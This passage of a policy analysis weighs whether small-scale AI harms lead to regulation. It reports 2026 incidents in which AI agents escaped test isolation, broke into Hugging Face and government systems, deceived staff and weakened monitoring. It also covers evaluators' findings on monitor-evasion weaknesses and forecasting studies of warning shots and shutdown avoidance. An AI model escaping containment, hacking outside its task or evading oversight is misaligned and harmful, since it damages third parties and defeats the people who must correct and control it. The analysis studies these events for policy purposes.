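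METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the attack in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be seeking information about how the test was scored. Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until July 20. It disclosed this the next day.

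Other disclosures soon followed. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a fourth in September. Google and OpenAI made further disclosures that month. OpenAI's agents had broken into or probed US and Australian government websites, including the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* also mentions Canadian government systems.

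Some of the incidents disclosed in October were odd rather than destructive. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists several from Anthropic, whose agents tried to apply for visas on a State Department website, submitted a false tip about a homicide in Philadelphia and avoided paying a fee for public voter data in Georgia. OpenAI reported that agents doing routine internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring. By October 23, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

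What happened in July may have been an ordinary failure of computer security, since the agents were told to hack and did so. That explanation fits the later cases less well, because nobody had asked an agent to deceive its employer's staff while writing code.

Responsibility was unusually clear because the developers themselves said their systems had carried out the intrusions. However, the evidence is limited because outsiders mostly know what the developers chose to tell them. Hugging Face could see that somebody had attacked it, but OpenAI had the records that identified the attacker. The New York Times reported on September 29 that, to keep releases on schedule, OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. If that is accurate, commercial pressure helped cause the harms, as the incentives hypothesis predicts.

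The victims were companies and public agencies, which may prefer not to talk about an intrusion. There was no equivalent of the parents who testified about chatbots and their children's suicides. The danger was the right kind for a warning shot, but the harm lacked the identifiable victims who helped bring about most of the quick laws in earlier cases.

### Pauses the companies chose

Heath (2026) reported on August 18 in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The company later said that its largest planned training run had stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

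OpenAI's second pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company announced on September 25 that it was pausing training of its most capable models. Three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

The training pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that gave them a way to reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws. OpenAI also said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

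Training resumed on October 1, six days after the announcement, but OpenAI did not tell the public that the pause had ended until October 23. A day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said they had not verified the fixes.

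These decisions, including the shelving of a new model, cost OpenAI money, so they count against any version of the incentives hypothesis in which companies never give up revenue for safety. But the pauses were short, OpenAI decided when each one began and ended, and its competitors did not have to pause. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to look careful, since it faced several inquiries and possibly many lawsuits.

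In an essay published on September 12, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay without making a similar commitment.

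A week later, the essay prompted four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini to file a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever the case's merits, competitors who agree to develop a product more slowly look a lot like a cartel, even if their motive is safety. Companies would therefore risk a lawsuit by agreeing among themselves to the strict shared rule that helps both competitors in the race model, whereas a law that slowed all of them would not carry that risk.

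### Developers ask for rules and the president refuses

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that eighteen months later the company asked for compulsory national rules covering testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before deployment. Those evaluations could delay OpenAI's own products, so the request is better evidence of a real change in its position than a general call for regulation would be.

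Anthropic drafted a bill and circulated it to a few congressional offices in October. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal court to block a model only if the model created "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

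An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably not have met that threshold unless the government could persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including California's SB 53. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs then said the company would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

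Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the developers' safety worries are "very genuinely held", but that the developers also have a commercial interest in rules. Mozilla estimated in a September report that leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of open-weight competitors, which anyone can download. Many of these competing models are Chinese and cheaper. If their developers found the rules hard to follow, the rules would protect the companies asking for them.

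In the papers for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some proposed laws could nationalize frontier AI systems or require their shutdown.

Donald Trump, by contrast, called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" in September and promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry". When he met China's president later that month, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

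The incentives hypothesis cites both commercial and geopolitical obstacles to regulation. In Washington that autumn, the geopolitical one, fear of losing a lead, seems to have been stronger. Two of the leading developers asked for binding rules, for mixed reasons, and the government declined to support them, largely in the name of American leadership. Other companies may well have lobbied against such rules.

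### Which responses were binding

The table lists the main responses of 2026. Its last column shows whether each began before or after July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible.

| Date | Response | Binding? | Begun before or after July 21? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 11 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Yes | Before |
| July 23 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Only if it passes | Before (draft in June) |
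| July 23 | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Only if it passes | After |
| August | OpenAI pauses some frontier training | Voluntary | After |
| August | Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Voluntary | After |
| September 9 | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes, but mainly about evaluators and auditors | Before |
| September 9–11 | Senators of both parties question OpenAI | No, letters asking for information | After |
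| September 12 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise access for outside evaluators | Voluntary | After |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Voluntary | After |
| September 25 | The US and China agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | Voluntary | After |
| September 28 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary | After |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary | After |
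| October 4 | Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force | No, it will write a report | After |
| October 15 | News of FTC subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, but only for documents | Before (subpoenas after) |
| October 16 | Federal agencies publish ten practices for incidents | Voluntary | After |
| November 19 | Trump and Xi agree on humans in military decisions | Voluntary and unwritten | After |

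By early December, no response that began after the disclosure had become a binding rule on how developers build or test their models. Illinois already had its frontier safety law before the attack, so the attack cannot explain that law. California's legislature had been considering its two bills since early 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed them seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so the intrusions may have helped them through the final stage. The California laws set up a certification system for independent evaluators and a register of auditors, so they regulate the people who check AI systems more than the companies that build them.

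They could still matter later, because a legislature that wants to make audits compulsory will need auditors, and California will have a list of them.

The accord of September 29 commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia to internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks these promises, but *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care* (Schildkraut, 2026) raises the possibility that a company could face one in court. In a negligence suit, the court asks whether the company took the care that a reasonable company would have taken. A victim's lawyer could argue that the industry defined reasonable care for itself when it signed the accord. No court has yet ruled on this argument.

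The ten practices came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. The agencies urge developers to limit the tools and networks that agents can access and to keep the monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. This is good advice, and it fits the danger that had just appeared better than any of the laws that followed deepfakes or chatbot suicides, but developers don't have to follow it.

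Trump's Super Intelligence Force is named after the administration's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and promised an assessment of risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027.

### Investigators with limited powers

The Federal Trade Commission has the only tool in the table that can already compel a frontier developer to act. According to Lau and colleagues, it subpoenaed documents on the recent incidents and the companies' safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. By late October it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

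The request for marketing materials suggests how far the inquiry can go. The commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could punish a developer that had misled customers about its safeguards. It has no general power to license models or stop a company from training one. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI's disclosure, so the intrusions widened or focused it but did not start it.

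Senators also questioned OpenAI, seven weeks after the disclosure. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to Altman about the attack, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) connects their demands with growing worry in Washington about AI programs that elude human control.

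Florida has gone much further by trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If it succeeded and the order held, one state would have imposed heavy regulation on a company based in another.

### A bill that leaves out its own cause

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes the bill as a response to the attack. It would require developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost a developer up to $20 million a day.

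The act would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million to train, are offered to others, and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A covered incident must also occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". As worded, the act would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

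The exclusion exists because developers need to provoke bad behavior in tests, and a duty to report all of it would overwhelm the department or discourage testing. It makes sense for a test that stays contained, but very little sense for one that ends in someone else's network. Legislators could fix this with a sentence, but the gap shows that a rule can follow quickly from a harm and address the right danger, yet still fail to cover it.

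Lieu wanted the bill passed before the old Congress ended, but in late November it was still in committee. In September, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Members of Congress kept making new proposals. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports an October bill on AI risk management from three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. A bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would let people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack them. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest. Their proposal would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring. Their criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without authorization.

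Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues add that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. The caucus wants to curb the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership in it, so even the reformers accept part of the geopolitical argument.

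There are now plenty of proposals in what Kingdon calls the policy stream, and events have added problems to the problem stream. It is harder to say which event prompted lawmakers to act. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with two leading Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune. People with knowledge of the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly that the companies were "gambling with our lives".

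Because a resignation harms nobody, the bill would have been poor evidence that small-scale harms lead to regulation even if it had become law. Coxon's warning might, however, have reached fewer people without that summer's intrusions. It is nearly impossible to tell how much any single event contributes to a cascade of the kind Kuran and Sunstein described.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

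The race model has no authority above the two states, so joint action by the United States and China is the response that matters most for the geopolitical half of the dispute. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. On the morning of his summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that this was China's position too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi urged safeguards at the same summit to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

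They nevertheless agreed to a continuing dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times.

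American AI agents have already entered the systems of a close ally by accident. If one did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have good reason to suspect an attack. A prompt admission through the channel could prevent retaliation, though it would not make another escape less likely.

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the promise covered any "major military operation" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the promise, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how anyone would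 monitor it. Like the test ban, the promise rules out little that either side wants to do, since few generals would like to let a machine decide to start a war.

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China lead, and adds that he gave no details. He told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When asked what that meant, he said they had not got into definitions (HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*).

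The US and China continued to compete over AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centers abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to the state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the contest for supremacy, and that American developers needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

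The only binding AI measure Washington took that month was aimed at a rival. It may slow Chinese development, and in the race model a larger lead lets the leader be more careful, but the measure does nothing to make the leader take that care.

Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that he expects deadly mistakes with military AI to recur until one is disastrous enough to make everybody think again. His forecast fits the incentives hypothesis up to the point of that disaster.

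### Why a few months cannot settle it

The scrutiny hypothesis predicted that harms like these would alarm people, and that the alarm would lead to binding rules aimed at a loss of control. The alarm reached both parties in Congress, two of the leading developers and eventually a president who had called it a hoax, but no such rules had followed by December 2. The incentives hypothesis predicted voluntary promises, stalled bills and constant reference to China, and it describes what governments did up to that date rather better. However, it did not predict that OpenAI would stop its own training twice.

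But December 2 was only 134 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Of the medicine, aviation and car statutes that followed a disaster, only the 1962 drug law came faster. In October 1956, four months after the Grand Canyon collision, a defender of the scrutiny hypothesis could have pointed only to hearings.

Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note that Democrats will also gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Its new members will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto with everyone voting would still take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Without those votes, a safety law depends on Trump, whose position has changed more than once since September.

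An intrusion that kills or impoverishes nobody may not be enough to make a legislature act, however much it alarms specialists, and most people in the Engagious focus groups had not heard of the attack on Hugging Face. This is a reasonable defense of the scrutiny hypothesis after one incident, but if its supporters make it after every incident, the hypothesis no longer predicts anything.

I would give the scrutiny hypothesis until the new Congress ends in January 2029. If agents keep breaking into other people's systems until then and the federal government still requires nothing of the agents' developers, the hypothesis will have failed in the country where it matters most, though one president's veto might be partly to blame. If Congress instead gives the government power to suspend a dangerous model, and the government uses that power on an American company while China is close behind,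 the incentives hypothesis will be very hard to defend.

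## What forecasters expect regulation and warning shots to do

Three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, 22 forecasters estimated how likely new AI rules and serious AI accidents of that kind were by 2030. They also estimated how each would change their estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe. Their answers bear on both hypotheses, but less directly than the question titles suggest.

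### From a tournament to an eight-week argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 forecasters. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

The two groups were often much closer on short-term questions. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Both dates were too late, since systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

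FRI ran the 2023 study to find out why the long-term estimates differed so much. The 11 skeptics had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament, and FRI expected the 11 concerned researchers to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned researchers. FRI chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the results can't show how common either view is among experts.

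The participants argued for eight weeks in an online forum and in one-to-one video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The participants made forecasts on 33 of these, spending about ten minutes on each. They spent about an hour on each of four more, whose titles begin with "Platform" because participants answered them on the project's website.

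Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe strictly, as either human extinction or a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believe the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. A disaster that killed most people but let the survivors rebuild would not count. When participants instead estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

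The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, with final estimates ranging from 2.4% to 55%. "Belief updating in AI-risk debates", the researchers' 2025 account of this work in *Risk Analysis*, has the same central finding that long discussion moved neither side much.

One result from a survey of long-term outcomes suggests that the skeptics expected more restraint than the concerned group. The skeptics gave a median chance of 20.4% that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not deployed it widely, "because of coordinated human decisions, prohibitive costs to deployment, or some other reason". The concerned group gave 4%. But the question combines deliberate restraint with expense, so a skeptic who thought powerful AI would cost too much to run would also have given a high number.

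### How much regulation they expected

The table gives the wording of the questions closest to the two hypotheses and each group's median forecast.

| Title | What had to happen by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Req testing | "the US government implements regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed" | 80% | 10% |
| Muehlhauser policies | At least four of 12 policy ideas "are being implemented" | 65% | 15% |
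| Platform: AI regulation | The US federal government has "formally implemented at least 5 out of the 12 policy ideas" | 36% | 50% |
| 6 month pause | "enforced international agreements to stop/pause further AI capabilities research and development", for at least six months | 5% | 3% |
| Warning shot | An AI system causes "more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage" within three days | 17% | 3% |

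The skeptics forecast more regulation than the concerned group only on the question "Platform: AI regulation", though someone who knew only their arguments might expect them to do so on every question.

The policy ideas come from "12 tentative ideas for US AI policy", which Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published in April 2023. Several would be heavy regulation, such as a license to develop frontier models, mandatory testing, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. Others are much milder. The government could fund safety research, fund defensive computer security, let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, require reports of some incidents, and clarify when developers are liable for harm. Those five would be enough for a "yes" on "Platform: AI regulation" without requiring any developer to delay a model, so the skeptics' 50% is not a forecast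 of heavy regulation.

This also explains how a skeptic could give 50% to five of the ideas and only 10% to compulsory testing, which need not be among the five. The concerned group may have read the testing question more loosely. The question doesn't specify which AI systems need tests or how strict the tests must be, so a modest rule for a few systems might count. The US Food and Drug Administration already requires evidence of safety for some medical AI, so a generous judge could have answered "yes" in 2023.

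The wording cannot fully explain the forecasts. If the government formally implements five of the ideas, it has also implemented at least four, so at least four should be no less likely than five. The concerned forecasters' medians are consistent with this, at 65% for four and 36% for five, but the skeptics' medians are not, at 15% for four and 50% for five. The extra time may be the reason, since a forecaster with ten minutes might not read Muehlhauser's list, while one with an hour would see how mild some of its ideas are.

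Low forecasts of regulation are also compatible with the scrutiny hypothesis. The median skeptic thought a warning shot very unlikely by 2030. Someone with that view could be sure that governments would clamp down after a warning shot and still expect few new rules.

FRI did not collect forecasts of how likely heavy regulation would be if an AI had already done limited damage, so its data cannot test the hypothesis directly. Participants forecast regulation and accidents separately, and said how each would change their estimate of existential risk.

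### What regulation would do to their estimates

For each event, a participant gave three probabilities: that the event would happen, that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and that AI would do so if the event happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen:

P(catastrophe if no event) = [P(catastrophe) − P(event) × P(catastrophe if event)] ÷ [1 − P(event)]

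Yael, for example, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%. She gave a 31.5% chance that AI models would be found to be able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and would raise her estimate to 30.5% if that happened. If it didn't, her estimate would have to fall to 19.4%, which is (0.229 − 0.315 × 0.305) ÷ 0.685.

The next table shows the medians, including those for an international body to promote and verify AI safety standards, with the US and China as members and a budget of at least $20 million. The concerned gave this a 25% chance and the skeptics 15%.

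| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Skeptics, if yes | Skeptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Four of the 12 ideas | 20% | 22.86% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Five of the 12 ideas | 18% | 27.77% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| International safety body | 17% | 22.22% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Six-month pause | 9% | 21.75% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| Warning shot | 32% | 22% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
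| Escalating warning shots (quick forecast) | 37% | 23.33% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (longer forecast) | 17% | 23.38% | 1.30% | 0.10% |

The concerned group thought strong measures would help but did not expect them. They gave compulsory testing an 80% chance but thought it would leave their median unchanged. They gave a six-month pause a 5% chance and thought it would cut the median to 9%. These forecasts fit the incentives hypothesis, which allows for plenty of regulation as long as it is too weak to matter.

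The skeptics' estimates barely change in absolute terms because they start so low. Five of the 12 policies would change them by 0.04 percentage points. In proportion to the original risk, however, those policies would change the two groups' medians by similar amounts.

The study also measured how much a participant would learn from each question, which it called the value of information. Suppose someone's estimate is p now and would be q after a "yes". The gain from a "yes" is

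q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The gain from a "no" is calculated the same way, and the value of information is the average of the two gains, weighted by how likely each answer is. A question about an enormous but nearly impossible event therefore scores low. The researchers compared each score with the value of knowing whether AI will cause the catastrophe. In their example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% gives an event a 35% chance, and would raise the 20% to 28% after a "yes" and lower it to 15.7% after a "no". This question provides about 2% of the information that knowing the outcome would.

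By this measure, the question "Platform: AI regulation" scores 0.44% for the median concerned participant and 0.02% for the median skeptic. The question on compulsory testing scores zero for both. The concerned participants would learn more from the opinions of people they trust. The question of whether at least three of five named safety researchers will halve their own estimates of the risk scores 2.43%, and if they did, the median concerned estimate would fall to 6%. Regulation ranked sixth among the skeptics' questions, but Rosenberg and colleagues repeated the ranking on random resamples of the participants and concluded that its high rank was probably due to chance.

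A new law would also do little to settle the disagreement between skeptics and concerned participants. For a typical pair with one from each group, learning whether four of the 12 ideas were being implemented would widen the disagreement by about 7% on average, because concerned participants would react to the news and most skeptics would not.

### What they did when governments paid attention

The study began a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, and the concerned group could react to real policy news while it ran. Six members of the group lowered their estimates. Three of them cited greater attention from politicians and the public, and their estimates fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. The forecaster who went from 21% to 18% had left regulation out of the original estimate and now thought it "somewhat likely" that at least the EU and the US would adopt rules that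 meaningfully reduced the risk.

Of the other three, one had found the record of humans driving related species extinct less bleak than expected, another gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, and the third gave no reason.

These changes are hard to reconcile with what the concerned group said about policies in the abstract. One person halved a 60% estimate partly because the shift in public awareness made coordination and a slowdown seem more likely, yet the group's median would have been only about three points lower with four of Muehlhauser's ideas than without them. Rosenberg and colleagues list this mismatch among the reasons to doubt that people will update as they predict. The changes don't support the scrutiny hypothesis, though, because the attention followed the release of an impressive product rather than a small-scale harm.

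One skeptic also cited regulation, expecting new restrictions to discourage open-source work, which would slow AI progress and so reduce the risk. The concerned group would also see stagnation caused by regulation as a form of safety, but few companies would welcome it.

### What a warning shot would do

A single warning shot would make both groups more worried. It would raise the concerned group's median from 22% to 32% and the skeptics' from 0.10% to 0.25%. On balance, then, both groups expected a warning shot to reveal more danger than the response to it would remove.

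That counts against the most optimistic version of the scrutiny hypothesis, but the event in question, ten thousand deaths in three days, would be more than three times as deadly as the attacks of September 11, 2001. If AI could do that by 2030, it would be far more dangerous than the skeptics believed, and no plausible regulation would restore their old confidence. We can infer little from this result about how they would respond to a death or a break-in.

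"Escalating warning shots" required a disaster in which AI kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by one in which it kills at least 100,000 or does at least $10 billion of damage. In the quick forecasts, the concerned group gave this a 9% chance and the skeptics 0.2%. In the longer forecasts, the medians were 5% for the concerned group and 0.25% for the skeptics.

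Almost any such pair would also count as a warning shot, so the two questions together give a rough idea of what each group expected after a first disaster. The concerned group's quick forecasts of 9% and 17% suggest that a larger disaster would follow about half the time, while the skeptics' 0.2% and 3% suggest about one time in 15. The skeptics may trust society to correct its mistakes, or they may doubt that AI could do so much damage twice. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, since the medians may come from different people.

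Forecasts of how escalating warning shots would affect existential risk are much less stable. In the quick version, warning shots would raise the concerned group's median to 37%. In the longer version, the median would fall to 17%, below the group's starting point of 25%.

The main text of the question was the same both times. The longer version added that ordinary military uses, such as AI drones in the war in Ukraine, would not count, but that a terrorist attack with a far deadlier weapon made with AI would. Falls in share prices would not count as damage either. These changes remove some of the less alarming ways to get a "yes", so if they had any effect, they should have made the concerned more worried. Perhaps the terrorist example made some of them think of misuse, which is weaker evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

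The difference in who answered may matter more. Only seven of the 11 concerned participants appear in the breakdown of one version, and with so few people, one absence can change the median a lot. Individual estimates also varied widely. The median risk of catastrophe after escalating warning shots was 17%, but one concerned participant would put it at 90% and another at 6%.

The skeptics moved in the opposite direction when they had more time. Their median after escalating warning shots was 0.32% in the quick version and 1.30% in the longer one, which is 13 times their median without such events. This shift is easier to understand, because a second, larger disaster within three years would mean that AI was more dangerous than they had thought and that the response to the first disaster had failed. For a skeptic who relies on correction, that would come close to refuting the scrutiny hypothesis.

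Participants also considered a warning without victims, in which METR, the organization that later reviewed the attack on Hugging Face, or a similar group would conclude that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a controlled environment. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise their risk estimate tenfold, to 1%. Five concerned participants would raise theirs by 5 to 20 percentage points, but two would lower theirs sharply.

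Some of the concerned participants thought such a finding would reduce the risk by provoking a policy response. Riley thought it would make an adequate response more likely but would also mean that less time remained, and could not say which mattered more. James, the skeptic who compared humanity to an immune system, expected people to strengthen their safeguards. So some participants on both sides expected a demonstration to prompt a useful reaction even before anyone was hurt.

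### Warning shots that disable the response

Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers on FRI's *Conditional Trees* study interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then made forecasts on these questions. The long-term outcome, narrower than in the 2023 study, was a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

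The most informative question for the superforecasters was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet with an "ineffectual response" by 2050. On average, it provided 6.34% of the information that perfect foresight would. The question closely matches the dispute between the two hypotheses, because a "yes" requires both the harm and the failure to deal with it. A popular question about restrictions on computing power, taken from existing forecasting websites, provided only 0.13%.

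The "administrative disempowerment warning shot", in which AI systems freeze many people's assets or keep them from voting, ranked second at 3.55%. It also covers AI restricting the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months, or limiting internet access for more than 10% of the population for as long. The experts who considered this question thought extinction was more than twice as likely with such an event as without it.

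A reader found that surprising, since a warning shot might push politicians and AI companies to act. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had made forecasts on each question, so nobody should read much into one number. They also thought the experts might expect this kind of warning shot to produce little useful reaction, or to be especially hard to recover from. They added that many of the same people had taken part in the 2023 study, where the concerned group's estimate fell after escalating warning shots, mostly because participants expected the warning shots to prompt a response.

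The second explanation is plausible because an AI that can stop citizens from voting or freeze their bank accounts has already damaged the institutions that would have to regulate it, whereas the legislature and the courts still work after a chemical leak or a plane crash. The scrutiny hypothesis applies only to harms that alarm governments and leave them able to act, which may be one reason why people who expect warning shots to help still fear this one. But chance is also a good explanation, because the reversal in the 2023 study came from a change in procedure alone.

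The Delphi study of late 2025 came closer to estimating the effect of regulation itself, because its experts judged the same risks with and without practical efforts to reduce them. But it did not cover how likely those efforts are, which is where the two hypotheses differ.

### How far to trust the numbers

The concerned group put the risk at 18% with regulation and 27.77% without. Most participants seem to have imagined a world in which the policies had passed and asked what else would be true of it, rather than estimating how much risk the policies themselves would remove. The government might have passed them because AI had become frightening, which would make regulation look less protective than it is. Or that world might have more competent politicians, who would also do other useful things, which would make regulation look more protective than it is. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore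 decline to say whether participants thought any event would be good or bad in itself.

The same ambiguity affects forecasts about warning shots. The concerned group's estimates with and without a warning shot differ by ten points, but that difference combines what the accident would reveal about AI with how people would respond to it. If an accident revealed enough danger, forecasters could give a higher estimate even if it also led to excellent regulation.

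Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same words. If told that a model resisted shutdown, someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine it defying a government, while a skeptic may imagine a minor lab result that only technically meets the definition. They would then appear to disagree about what the event means, even though they might react the same way to any particular case.

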